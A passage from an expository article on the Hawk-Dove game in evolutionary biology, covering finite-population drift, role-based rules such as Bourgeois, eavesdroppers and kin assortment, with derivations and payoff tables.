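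Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers modelled the competition mathematically in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*. In a population of fixed size K, two random members meet, and one replaces the other with a copy of itself. If their average payoffs in the current population are equal, each is equally likely to be copied. Otherwise, the type with the higher payoff is more likely to be copied, and its probability rises above 50% in proportion to the difference in payoff. In the running example, a payoff advantage of 1 raises the probability from 50% to about 54%.

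When K is large, selection quickly returns the population to the line of rest points after each disturbance. Movement along the line is slow, taking a time proportional to K, because selection favors no point on it over another. The population drifts until it reaches one end, where either the mixers have taken over or they have died out and left only Hawks and Doves.

We can see why a larger population does not help the mixers by comparing the sizes of two effects:

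- The average squared gap between the share of Hawk play and V/C settles at about 2/K in this model. With K = 2,000, the typical gap is about three percentage points. Since the mixers' advantage depends on the squared gap, it is also proportional to 1/K, and it raises their share at an average rate of m/(2K).
- Luck moves the share of mixers up or down at random, with a variance of m(1 − m)/K per unit of time.

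If K doubles, both effects halve. Let u(m) be the probability that the mixers eventually take over when their current share is m. This probability must not change on average as the population takes its next small random step, which requires

(m/2K)u′ + (m(1 − m)/2K)u″ = 0.

K cancels, so it affects how long the outcome takes but not how likely it is. With u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the solution is

u(m) = 1 − (1 − m)².

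When C = 2V, a population split equally among Hawks, Doves and mixers is at a rest point. From there, the mixers take over with probability 5/9, or about 56%, compared with one third under pure chance.

For C = 2V, the formula that Nunn and colleagues published gives a slightly lower probability for equal thirds, about 51%, and differs from the formula above by at most about five percentage points. The formula above follows from the paper's own replacement rule, so the published one seems to contain an error in the treatment of the noise. The paper reports that its curve agrees with simulations using K = 2,000 and a thousand runs per starting point, enough to distinguish 51% from 56%. But those runs simulated the noise equations rather than individual animals. The paper's definition of the matrix that generates the noise, taken literally, does not give the intended covariances, so the simulations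 could share the error. Under either formula, the probability is well above a third, well below one and independent of K.

Mixers replace a population of Hawks and Doves more easily than the reverse. A single mixer that arises among Hawks and Doves takes over with probability of about 2/K, twice the probability from chance alone. A Hawk and a Dove that arise together among mixers replace them all with probability of about 4/K². With K = 2,000, these probabilities are one in a thousand for the mixer and one in a million for the pair. If these three types were the only ones possible and mutation kept producing them, the population would spend most of its time as mixers.

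### When other strategies can arise

Mutation could also produce an animal that plays Hawk 10% or 70% of the time. Nunn and colleagues simulated a population of 2,000 with C = 2V, in which three equally common types played Hawk with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. In the run they show, the 0.3 type died out, leaving a mixture of two types that were both far from the equilibrium value of 0.5.

When two strategies are on the same side of V/C, one is lost after a time proportional to K. Strategies on opposite sides coexist for a time that grows exponentially with K, because each does better when it is rare. With three strategies, the first to be lost is therefore almost always one of the two on the same side.

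This makes it hard to apply adaptive dynamics, a standard theory of gradual evolution, which assumes that each mutant either replaces the residents or dies out before the next one appears. A mixture of Hawks and Doves lasts too long for that. Nunn and colleagues instead assume that mutants appear rarely enough for one of three competing strategies to be lost in between, but often enough that pairs on opposite sides of V/C are still present. They then compare two cases for C = 2V:

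- All animals play Hawk less than half of the time. Hawk play is then too rare overall, so a mutant that plays Hawk slightly more often has a direct advantage, which increasingly outweighs luck as K grows. Evolution moves the population towards the equilibrium strategy, and the typical distance from it shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.
- Some lifelong Hawks are also present. Their number adjusts until the overall share of Hawk play is one half, so a mutant closer to the equilibrium strategy gains only from chance disturbances. Its advantage stays about as weak as luck however large K is, and strategies can remain far from one half for a long time.

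Whether mixers evolve can thus depend on which types are already present. Changes in the environment may also favour mixers. Nunn and colleagues cite work by Dieckmann and Metz, who found that everyone ends up playing the equilibrium mix if payoffs fluctuate over time or if different strategists have contests at different rates.

Frequent mutation has an effect of its own. Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, studied a finite population in which a mutant's probability of playing Hawk can be any number between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. They assumed that the game has only a small effect on reproduction. If µ is the population size times the probability that a newborn is a mutant, the most common strategy plays Hawk with probability

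(V/C)(1 + µ/2) − µ/4.

When mutation is very rare, the most common strategy plays Hawk with probability V/C. In the running example with µ = 1, this probability is 25% instead of 33%, and when µ reaches 4, the most common strategy is pure Dove. Random mutants play Hawk half of the time on average, which is more often than V/C in this example, so more peaceful strategies do better among them. If V/C is above one half, mutation instead makes the most common strategy more aggressive. The equilibrium mix always remains more common than the average strategy. But these differences are small. In simulations with V = 2, C = 5 and a population of 10, all strategies had densities within about 2% of the average.

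### Animals that cannot fight themselves

The value V/C itself needs a correction in small populations, because no animal can be its own opponent. Suppose a population of N animals contains i Hawks and N − i Doves. A Hawk has i − 1 possible opponents that are Hawks, but a Dove has i. Hawks therefore meet slightly fewer Hawks than Doves do, and their average payoff exceeds that of Doves by

(NV − (i − 1)C)/(2(N − 1)).

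The two payoffs are equal when

i = NV/C + 1.

With 20 animals, the equilibrium is 7.7 Hawks instead of the 6.7 given by V/C. The difference is always one extra Hawk, which matters among 20 animals but is negligible among 2,000.

A population of mixers needs a different calculation. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, generalised the ESS to finite populations. There, a mutant can spread not only by raising its own payoff but also by lowering everyone else's. As the previous section showed, an animal that plays Hawk instead of Dove changes its own payoff by (V − Cx)/2 and costs its opponent (V + Cx)/2. In an infinite population that loss makes no difference to the average competitor. In a population of N, the opponent is one of only N − 1 rivals, so the average rival loses (V + Cx)/(2(N − 1)). The mutant gains on its rivals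 as long as

(V − Cx)/2 + (V + Cx)/(2(N − 1)) > 0,

and the two sides balance at

x = (V/C) × N/(N − 2).

At this point an animal that plays Hawk more often would lower its own payoff, but it would lower the average payoff of its rivals by just as much. With only two animals, lowering the rival's payoff is as good as raising one's own, so both should always play Hawk.

| Population size | Share of Hawks at which Hawks and Doves earn the same | Share of Hawk play in a stable population of mixers |
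|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| 20 | 38.3% | 37.0% |
| 100 | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| 1,000 | 33.4% | 33.4% |

Small groups should thus be more aggressive than large ones with the same V and C. Doves can disappear if N is smaller than 2C/(C − V), because Hawks then earn more than Doves in every possible mixture. With V = 5 and C = 6, this happens in any population of fewer than 12 animals, although the standard formula predicts 17% Doves.

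Simulations show a small deviation in the same direction. In *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, Hauert (2006) simulated a finite well-mixed population playing a family of games that includes the snowdrift game. The results matched the theory very well, but where cooperators and defectors coexist, the share of cooperators was slightly lower than predicted. Hauert attributed this to a difference in the strength of selection above and below the equilibrium, so the fact that individuals don't play against themselves is probably not the whole explanation.

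### How long both types last

Without mutation, a finite population of lifelong Hawks and Doves eventually loses one of the two types. In any generation there is some chance, however small, that no Hawk leaves offspring, and the same is true of Doves. A lost type cannot return, so the two types coexist only temporarily, and the question is for how long.

*Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* (Antal and Scheuring, 2006) calculates how long it takes for one type to replace the other in a population of N animals. It uses the Moran process, a standard model in which one animal reproduces at each step, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member. The number of Hawks changes by at most one at each step, so it follows a random walk that ends at 0 or N. The walk ends quickly if one type always does better, or if whichever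 type is common does better. In the Hawk-Dove game, each type does better when rare, so selection keeps pushing the walk away from both ends, and the time it takes to reach one grows exponentially with N.

Fitness cannot be negative in this model, so we add a baseline to every payoff in the running example. With a baseline of 2, the average time until one type is lost, starting from equilibrium, is roughly as follows, in generations of N births.

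| Population size | Generations if payoffs made no difference | Generations in the Hawk-Dove game |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 27 |
| 100 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 127 | 130,000 |

In a population of 20, selection only doubles the time until one type is lost. In a population of 200, it makes that time a thousand times longer, and at 1,000 the mix would far outlast any real species. As Hauert puts it, the waiting times often become "exceedingly long", so the temporary equilibrium is what matters in practice.

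These times apply when contests have a large effect on reproduction. With a baseline of 2, a Hawk that met only Hawks would leave no offspring. With a baseline of 20, contests matter much less, and a population has to be almost seven times larger to get the same exponential protection against losing a type. A population of a few hundred animals that rarely fight over anything important could therefore lose one of the types by chance.

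In the running example, the type that dies out is nearly always Hawk, because Hawks are rarer. The population then consists only of Doves until a new Hawk arises by mutation and spreads.

A population of mixers cannot lose either behaviour by chance, because every animal plays both. Unless mixer mutants are extremely rare, they would take over a large population of fixed types long before the Hawks or the Doves died out by chance. In the model of Nunn and colleagues with K = 2,000, about a thousand mixer mutants would have to arise, on average, before one took over.

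## Added strategies, roles and observers in a well-mixed population

The share V/C applies to animals that can only play Hawk, play Dove or mix the two. Real animals can also respond to what an opponent does during a fight, notice which of them arrived first, or watch other animals fight. Each of these abilities changes the outcome even if meetings stay random.

### Five strategies in the 1973 simulation

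In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, Hawk always attacks, Mouse flees from attackers, Bully attacks but gives in to resistance, and Retaliator only hits back. Prober-Retaliator hits back and also attacks unprovoked with 5% probability per move.

The five strategies can meet in 15 pairings, and the computer ran 2,000 contests of each. Every dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. A win added 60 points, a serious injury subtracted 100 and a scratch subtracted 2. Animals that escaped serious injury also got up to 20 points for saving time when a contest was short. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy named at the left.

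| | Hawk | Mouse | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 80.0 | 74.6 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 80.0 | 41.5 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 29.0 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Each column shows how the five strategies do in a population made up almost entirely of one of them. In the Hawk column, a Hawk earns −19.5, a Bully 4.9 and a Mouse 19.5, so Hawk is not an ESS. Mouse and Bully are not ESSs either, because other strategies earn more than they do in their own columns. In the Retaliator column, no strategy earns more than Retaliator's 29.0, and Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS.

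Strictly speaking, Retaliator is not an evolutionarily stable strategy. A Mouse among Retaliators earns 29.0, the same as a Retaliator does, because neither animal attacks first and they exchange only harmless moves. Retaliator would still be stable if it earned more against Mouse than Mouse does, but both earn 29.0 there too. Retaliators therefore cannot drive Mice out, and the number of Mice can drift up by chance.

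Probing is an advantage only against Mice. If Mice exceed 7% of a population of Retaliators, Prober-Retaliator does better than Retaliator and spreads. Mice do badly against Prober-Retaliators, so their numbers should then fall, and Retaliators regain the advantage. But Maynard Smith and Price noted that young, old, sick and injured animals may behave like Mice for non-genetic reasons. With a steady supply of such animals, Prober-Retaliator could stay the most common type. Hawks are rare whether Retaliator or Prober-Retaliator is the most common.

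The result holds under moderate changes in the settings but not extreme ones. If a single dangerous move caused a serious injury 90% of the time instead of 10%, striking first would decide most fights and Hawk would become an ESS. Hawk would also be the best strategy if retreating unhurt were as bad as a serious injury, as it might be in a species whose males fight only one battle in their lives.

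### A second stable state in the same table

Maynard Smith and Price's test covers only populations that consist almost entirely of one type, so mixtures need a separate test.

A population of only Hawks and Mice is close to the standard game. If h is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns 80 − 99.5h and a Mouse earns 29 − 9.5h. The two payoffs are equal at h = 51/90, or about 57%, which is near the 60% that V/C gives for a prize of 60 and an injury of 100. Bully can invade this mixture easily. It takes the prize from Mice as a Hawk does, and it loses much less against Hawks because it backs down.

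With only Hawks and Bullies, a Hawk earns 74.6 − 94.1h and a Bully earns 41.5 − 36.6h. These are equal at h = 33.1/57.5, or about 58% Hawks. Hawks earn more than Bullies below this frequency and less above it, so the mixture returns to this point after a disturbance. The table shows what all five strategies would earn in each population.

| | 57% Hawk, 43% Mouse | 58% Hawk, 42% Bully | All Retaliator |
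|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | 23.6 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| **Hawk** | 23.6 | 20.4 | −18.1 |
| **Bully** | 37.4 | 20.4 | 11.9 |
| **Retaliator** | −0.1 | 11.4 | 29.0 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | 13.2 | 13.6 | 26.9 |

None of the other three strategies can invade the mixture of Hawks and Bullies. J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves pointed this out in *Nature* in 1975, and Maynard Smith and Parker accepted the correction. Retaliators cannot invade because they return every attack, and more than half of their opponents are Hawks, which never stop attacking.

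The margin over Mouse is only 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. Each animal in a fight between Hawks scores roughly +60 or −100, so an average over 2,000 such fights can easily be off by nearly two points. If Mouse really did slightly better than the table shows, some Mice would join the mixture, but the Hawks would stay. Without Hawks, Bullies would displace the Mice, and Hawks could then invade the Bullies.

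The starting mixture therefore decides whether Hawks persist. If Retaliators enter a population of Hawks and Bullies at equilibrium and make up 10% of the new population, they do worse than both of the others and die out. At 40% they do better than both and take over. Selection does not move the Hawk-Bully population towards Retaliators, even though a population of Retaliators earns 29.0 per contest and one of Hawks and Bullies earns only 20.4.

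Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that two species with the same weapons and the same things to fight over can evolve different ways of fighting, depending on how their ancestors behaved. They compared this with ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos, which all run fast on open plains but have quite different anatomy.

### Owners and intruders

Maynard Smith and Parker asked what happens if both animals can see a difference between them that affects neither the value of the prize nor who would win a fight, such as which of them reached a territory first. They called this an uncorrelated asymmetry.

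Animals can now follow rules that depend on their role. Maynard Smith later named the rule "play Hawk if you are the owner and Dove if you are the intruder" Bourgeois. The reverse rule is to play Dove as the owner and Hawk as the intruder. *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Kohli and Haslam, 2016) gives the payoffs for all four rules (Hawk, Dove, Bourgeois and its reverse), assuming that each animal is the owner in half of its contests. With V = 2 and C = 6, the payoffs are as follows.

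| | Hawk | Bourgeois | Reverse | Dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Bourgeois** | −1 | 1 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| **Reverse** | −1 | −1/2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Bourgeois column shows why the rule is stable:

- Two Bourgeois animals never fight, because one is always the owner and the other the intruder. Each wins half of the time, for an average of 1.
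- A Hawk takes the prize when the Bourgeois animal is the intruder, and gets 2. When the Bourgeois animal is the owner there is a fight, which is worth −2 on average. The two cases cancel to 0.
- A Dove gets 0 from a Bourgeois owner and 1 on average from a Bourgeois intruder, so it earns 1/2.
- An animal with the reverse rule fights whenever it is the intruder, and earns −1/2.

Bourgeois does strictly better than every alternative, so no tie-break is necessary.

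Bourgeois can also invade the mixture of Hawks and Doves. Against a population with one third Hawks, a Bourgeois animal earns 2/3, like everyone else. Payoffs against Bourgeois animals break the tie, since Bourgeois earns 1 in these meetings and the average resident earns 1/3. Once animals can respond to ownership, a Hawk frequency of V/C is therefore no longer an ESS.

Kohli and Haslam analysed the replicator equation for the four rules and found that Bourgeois and its reverse are both stable whenever C exceeds V. Their analysis of small disturbances can't determine whether the mixture of Hawks and Doves is stable, because a few Bourgeois animals have no advantage there until they begin to meet each other. Comparing 1 with 1/3 settles the question.

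Under Bourgeois, the average payoff is 1, as high as in a population of Doves. The loss described earlier disappears even though the share of Hawk play rises from one third to one half, since owners always play Hawk. If animals played Hawk at random half the time, a quarter of contests would be fights. Under Bourgeois there are no fights, because only the owner escalates. The owner's readiness to fight keeps the rule in place, although it is never tested.

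Owners have no built-in advantage over intruders in the model, so the reverse rule, in which intruders fight and owners retreat, works equally well. If both rules are present, the more common one spreads, as with driving on the left or the right. The same two animals never meet again in this game, so a loser cannot come straight back as an intruder and win. That possibility is part of the reason the reverse rule looks odd.

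### When the cue says something about strength

Most differences between contestants affect the outcome. Suppose one animal is larger and would win a fight with probability w. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that it is stable for the larger animal to escalate and the smaller one to retreat, as long as injury costs more than the prize is worth. But a "paradoxical" rule, under which the larger animal gives way, can also be stable. With a prize of V = 2 and an injury cost of C = 6, a large animal that breaks this rule gets into a fight worth 2w − 6(1 − w). This is negative if w is below three quarters, so the animal does better to keep giving way to its weaker rival.

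Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that paradoxical rules occur in nature, because a wider range of starting populations leads to the common-sense rule. They also proved, in a related model where the contestants differ in how much they have to gain, that the paradoxical rule cannot spread in a population that ignores the difference.

Fights return if the animals misjudge the cue. In another of their models, half of the animals are large and half are small, and large ones always beat small ones. Each animal judges whether its opponent is larger, smaller or equal, and is right two thirds of the time, though it never mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one or the reverse. With C = 3V, as in the running example, the ESS is to escalate only against an opponent that seems smaller. Two animals then fight only if they are the same size and each thinks the other is smaller. This happens in 1/2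 × 1/6 × 1/6 of contests, or about 1.4%, compared with 11% when there is no cue.

There was some evidence that animals use ownership in this way. Males of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon* occupy hilltops in California, where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally leaves after a brief challenge. Maynard Smith and Parker reported that Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark on the days between. When Gilbert released both there on the same day two weeks later, they fought a long contest and damaged each other, as Bourgeois predicts when both animals act as owners.

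The ethologist Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. The second male then left the pair alone. When the same two males swapped roles with another female, the male who was there first again kept her. The swap rules out that one male was simply stronger, but not that an owner has slightly more to lose because he has already spent effort on the female.

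### Two populations that meet only each other

In some conflicts players always have the same role, whereas an animal that owns a site today may be an intruder tomorrow. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2021) uses the example of buyers and sellers of houses. Each can insist on a better price (Hawk) or accept a worse one to close the deal (Dove). If both insist, the deal is likely to fail.

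Let p₁ be the share of Hawk play among buyers and p₂ the share among sellers. Buyers meet only sellers, so the advantage of playing Hawk as a buyer depends on p₂, and the other way round. The replicator equation becomes

dp₁/dt = p₁(1 − p₁)(V − Cp₂)/2

dp₂/dt = p₂(1 − p₂)(V − Cp₁)/2.

A Hawk share of V/C on both sides is still an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If slightly more buyers than this play Hawk, the extra Hawks meet only sellers, not each other as they would in a single population, so the sellers now do better with Dove. As sellers switch to Dove, Hawk becomes more profitable for buyers, and the two Hawk shares move further apart. Close to the equilibrium, the gap between p₁ and p₂ grows at the rate V(C − V)/(2C), the same rate at which a single population returns to equilibrium. In the running example, the gap doubles about once per unit of time.

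The process ends when one side always plays Hawk and the other always plays Dove. The side that began with more Hawks gets the whole prize of 2 in every contest, and the other side gets 0. There are no fights, and the average payoff is 1. This is the same pattern as under Bourgeois, with "buyer" in place of "owner", except that nobody changes roles, so the inequality is permanent.

According to Arigapudi and colleagues, the same happens under every rule of change that makes the behaviour with the higher payoff more common, and laboratory groups that could see the current payoffs did split this way. But the researchers doubt that this split describes house sales, where buyers and sellers tend to divide the gains fairly evenly and bargaining often fails.

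### Learning from a few trials

Arigapudi and Heller's explanation, in *Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2025), is that people rarely know the average payoff of each behaviour. In their model, newcomers gradually replace the members of both populations. Each newcomer tries Hawk k times and Dove k times, always against a new opponent, and then keeps the behaviour that gave the higher average payoff, or Dove if there is a tie.

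This can undo the one-sided outcome. For example, suppose that V = 2, C = 5 and k = 2, and that nearly all buyers play Hawk and nearly all sellers play Dove. A Hawk gets 2 from a Dove and −1.5 from another Hawk.

- A new buyer usually meets only Doves. Hawk pays 2 + 2 and Dove pays 1 + 1, so the buyer chooses Hawk. If one of the opponents in the two Hawk trials happens to be a Hawk, these trials pay only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the buyer chooses Dove.
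- A new seller usually meets only Hawks. Hawk pays −3 and Dove pays 0, so the seller chooses Dove. If one of the opponents in the Hawk trials happens to be a Dove, these trials pay 0.5, and the seller chooses Hawk.

If 1% of the people on each side behave unusually, a newcomer has about a 2% chance of meeting one of them in the two Hawk trials. About 2% of newcomers then behave unusually, so the share of such people grows and the one-sided outcome breaks down.

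For this to happen, a single surprise has to be enough to change a newcomer's mind on both sides. This requires

k < (C + V)/(C − V) and k ≤ (C + V)/V.

If everyone makes the same number of trials, both conditions hold and the exceptions multiply only when k = 2 and V/C is above one third. The two populations then always end up in a mixture. The model's equations give a Hawk share of about 42% on both sides if V/C is between one third and one half, and about 58% if it is higher. The share no longer rises smoothly with the value of the prize, because two trials can distinguish only a few cases. The running example, with V/C exactly one third, is on the boundary, where one surprise produces a tie, the newcomer plays Dove, and the one-sided outcome survives.

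With more trials, the one-sided outcome resists small disturbances, but a mixture may be stable as well, so the starting point determines which one the population reaches. Arigapudi and Heller show examples of this with V/C = 0.85. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that when all players use the same number of trials, k, and k is below 20, the mixture is stable if the prize is valuable enough. They give the requirement as V/C above 1/k, which seems to be a mistake, since their proof needs V/C above 1 − 1/k. With V/C = 0.4 and five trials, for example, the mixture is unstable even though V/C is above 1/k. With 20 or more trials, it is unstable even for the most valuable prizes.

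Newcomers may also differ in how many trials they make. The one-sided outcome is then unstable if the average number of trials per newcomer on one side, multiplied by the average on the other, exceeds 1. Anyone whose mind a single surprise would not change counts as zero in these averages.

A similar rule applies to newcomers who know the payoffs and need only learn how common Hawks are by observing k opponents. If everyone observes the same number of opponents, and at least two, the populations always split into Hawks and Doves. A mixture requires people to differ in how many opponents they observe. With V/C = 1/4, suppose three quarters of newcomers observe one opponent and the rest observe two. The product is 15/16, and the one-sided outcome is stable. If the better-informed quarter observes three opponents instead, the product rises to 9/8 and the outcome becomes unstable, so slightly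 better information can bring conflict back.

Arigapudi and colleagues computed the outcome for 360 combinations of V/C and sample sizes. When newcomers tried out both behaviours, the populations settled in a mixture with equal shares of Hawks on both sides in about 40% of cases and split completely in about half. When newcomers observed opponents instead, only 10% of cases led to a mixture. These percentages depend on the combinations tested, so they don't measure how common such mixtures are among real buyers and sellers. In a single population, learning from small samples has a much milder effect. The population still settles in a mixture, though not exactly at V/C.

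### Onlookers

In the models so far, animals know nothing about an opponent's past. In the 1973 table, the best reply to a Hawk is Mouse, so an animal benefits if others take it for a Hawk. Maynard Smith and Price expected selection to favour feigned rage, and then to favour animals that call the bluff. A sign that cannot be faked would be more useful. They suggested that the value of such a sign may explain musth in male elephants, a periodic state of wildness in which a dark fluid runs down the face and other elephants keep away.

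A recent victory is another such sign if others see it. *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, in Scientific American, reports that Siamese fighting fish and nightingales are among the species that watch or listen to the contests of others. The biologist Rufus Johnstone added such eavesdroppers to the Hawk-Dove game in 2001. An eavesdropper plays Dove against an opponent that won its last contest and Hawk against one that lost. Because eavesdroppers avoid dangerous opponents, they might be expected to reduce fighting.

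Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012) restate the model in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* and give the equilibrium. Whenever C exceeds V, Hawks, Doves and eavesdroppers coexist in the shares

Hawks: V/C

Eavesdroppers: 8V(C − V)/(C² + 8CV)

and Doves make up the rest. The share of lifelong Hawks is the same as without eavesdroppers, which replace only Doves. But an eavesdropper plays Hawk half of the time, because half of all animals lost their last contest. In the running example, 33% of the animals are Hawks, 48% are eavesdroppers and 18% are Doves, and the share of Hawk play rises from 33% to 58%.

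The frequency of fights follows from these shares. It is

(V/C) × (1 − C(C − V)/(C + 2V)²)

instead of V²/C². The table shows the result for V = 2.

| C | Hawks | Eavesdroppers | Doves | Fights without eavesdroppers | Fights with eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 28% | 5% | 44% | 63% |
| 6 | 33% | 48% | 18% | 11% | 25% |
| 12 | 17% | 48% | 36% | 2.8% | 8.9% |
| 60 | 3% | 20% | 76% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

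Eavesdroppers always make fights more frequent, and the increase approaches fivefold as injuries become very costly. In the running example, they lower the average payoff from 0.67 to 0.24.

The reason is that winning also helps a Hawk in its next contest. An eavesdropper gives way to a Hawk that has just won, giving it a payoff of 2, but fights one that has just lost, giving it an average payoff of −2. Since 48% of opponents are eavesdroppers, a win raises a Hawk's expected payoff from its next contest by about 1.9, almost as much as the prize is worth. Hawks win 78% of their contests, so eavesdroppers usually give way to them.

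Eavesdroppers avoid some fights, but not enough to make up for the extra aggression. If animals played Hawk 58% of the time without any information, a third of contests would turn into fights; with eavesdropping, a quarter do. In a version of the model in which each genotype produces all three kinds of animal, Baker and colleagues found that the extra fighting disappears as eavesdroppers' judgement of who won approaches chance.

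The model also assumes that all animals are equally strong, so a past win predicts only how eavesdroppers will behave in the next fight. If strength varies, a win is also evidence of strength. Weak animals can then gain more by avoiding a known winner than by trying to become one, and eavesdropping can make fights rarer.

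## How meeting neighbours changes the predicted share of hawks

So far, Hawks and Doves have faced the same mix of opponents. But many animals settle near where they were born, defend territories next to their kin or recognise relatives, so they meet their own type more often than they would by chance. The assortment a is the fraction of contests in which an animal is certain to meet its own type. In the rest, it meets a random member of the population. If x is the share of Hawks, a Hawk meets another Hawk with probability a + (1 − a)x, while a Dove meets a Hawk with probability (1 − a)x.

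In the contests with their own type, Hawks earn (V − C)/2 and Doves earn V/2, so Hawks are behind by C/2. In the random contests, Hawks are ahead by (V − Cx)/2, as in a well-mixed population. Weighting the two gives

Hawk's payoff − Dove's payoff = (1 − a)(V − Cx)/2 − aC/2,

which is zero at

x = V/C − a/(1 − a).

In the running example, with V = 2 and C = 6, Hawks disappear once assortment a reaches 1/4. A rare Hawk among Doves then fights another Hawk in a quarter of its contests and takes the prize from a Dove in the rest, so it earns an average of 1/4 × (−2) + 3/4 × 2 = 1, the same as a Dove. In general, Hawks disappear when a is at least V/(V + C). Assortment also allows some Doves to survive when V is greater than C, as long as V/C is less than 1/(1 − a).

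### Relatives that mix

The formula above applies to lifelong Hawks and lifelong Doves. If every animal mixes the two behaviours, and a is the probability that its opponent has inherited the same mix, the result is different:

x = (V/C)(1 − a)/(1 + a).

To derive the formula, suppose that nearly everyone plays Hawk with probability q and that a rare mutant plays it with probability p. The mutant meets its own type in a fraction a of its contests, so its payoff is aE(p, p) + (1 − a)E(p, q), where E is the average payoff defined earlier. As p rises from q, this payoff initially changes at the rate (1 − a)(V − Cq)/2 − aCq. Setting this rate to zero and solving for q gives the formula.

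| Assortment | Hawk share, fixed types | Average payoff, fixed types | Hawk share, mixers | Average payoff, mixers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.67 | 33% | 0.67 |
| 1/8 (as between cousins) | 19% | 0.83 | 26% | 0.80 |
| 1/4 (as between half siblings) | 0% | 1.00 | 20% | 0.88 |
| 1/2 (as between full siblings) | 0% | 1.00 | 11% | 0.96 |

Among mixers, Hawk play disappears only when a reaches 1. In a population of Doves, a mutant that plays Hawk with a small probability p gains in proportion to p against ordinary Doves. Against its own type, it loses only when both play Hawk, which has probability p². With p = 1%, that is one contest in ten thousand. A small enough p therefore always benefits the mutant when a is below 1. Lifelong Hawks cannot limit their aggression this way, so two of them fight every time they meet.

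W. D. Hamilton proposed that selection makes animals behave as if they valued a relative's offspring at a fraction of their own, equal to the degree of relationship. This measure is called inclusive fitness. *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games* (Bergstrom, 2000) recounts that Maynard Smith suggested extending it to games by adding the relative's weighted payoff to the animal's own and finding the ESS of the new game. Alan Grafen used the Hawk-Dove game in 1979 to show that this method can give the wrong answer.

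In the running example with a = 1/4, Maynard Smith's method applied to fixed types gives the mixers' formula, which predicts 20% Hawks when the correct answer is none. The method credits a Hawk among Doves with a gain of 1, for taking the whole prize instead of half, and subtracts a quarter of the 1 that its relative loses. The balance is +0.75, which implies that Hawks spread. The mistake is to treat the relative as a Dove. A quarter of the Hawk's opponents are Hawks like itself, and once they are counted, as calculated above, the Hawk gains nothing.

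Grafen wrote that for animals that mix Hawk and Dove, the inclusive fitness method "amazingly happens to give the correct answer". W. G. S. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted his argument in the same year and named the correct measure personal fitness. Inclusive fitness counts an animal's effect on its relatives' offspring, while personal fitness counts its relatives' effect on its own offspring. In a symmetric game, these effects are equal for a small change in behaviour, so both measures give the same balance point. But if an animal and its relative both switch from always playing Dove to always playing Hawk, they also fight each other, and only personal fitness includes the effect of that fight.

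Hines and Maynard Smith extended this to all symmetric games between two relatives in which animals can mix a fixed set of behaviours. Every mix that is an equilibrium under personal fitness is also one under inclusive fitness, but some equilibria under inclusive fitness are not equilibria under personal fitness. For traits that vary continuously, *Unifying genetic and game theoretic models of kin selection for continuous traits* (1998) found no simple correspondence between these two fitness methods and explicit genetic models, even when selection is weak.

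In Grafen's model, animals produce copies of themselves. Bergstrom checked the personal-fitness formula for animals with two parents by following a rare dominant gene, one that affects behaviour even if inherited from only one parent. Nearly every carrier has one carrier parent and one ordinary parent. If siblings share both parents, a carrier's sibling is also a carrier half the time, so a = 1/2. If they share a mother but only sometimes a father, a = 1/4 + s/4, where s is the probability that they have the same father. This method can show whether a new gene can invade a uniform population, but not the shares in a lasting mixture of genes, so the fixed-type figures in the table apply strictly only to animals that breed true.

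Assortment also affects the competition between mixers and fixed types, which depends on luck in a well-mixed population. If lifelong Hawks and Doves are in equilibrium, a rare mixer that plays Hawk with probability p earns more than either by

(aC/2)p(1 − p).

Two mixers that each play Hawk a third of the time fight in only one contest in nine. With a = 1/8 and p = 1/3, this gives mixers an advantage of 0.08 per contest in the running example. Unlike their advantage from chance disturbances, this one doesn't shrink as the population grows. If mixers can arise, they should therefore replace the fixed types in a large assorted population.

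The table shows that assortment reduces the shared loss from fighting. *Comparative statics of games between relatives* (2006) proves more generally that when a strategy is evolutionarily stable, a higher degree of relationship can only raise the players' personal fitness.

Eavesdroppers, which give way to recent winners and attack recent losers, weaken the effect of assortment. In the model of Baker and colleagues, the share of lifelong Hawks is still V/C − a/(1 − a) as long as all three types coexist. At a = 1/4 in the running example, no lifelong Hawks remain, and the population is 84% eavesdroppers and 16% Doves. Because eavesdroppers still attack recent losers, 41% of play is Hawk and about 15% of contests become fights, compared with 58% and 25% without assortment. Doves take over only when a exceeds about 0.53.

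### Neighbours are also rivals

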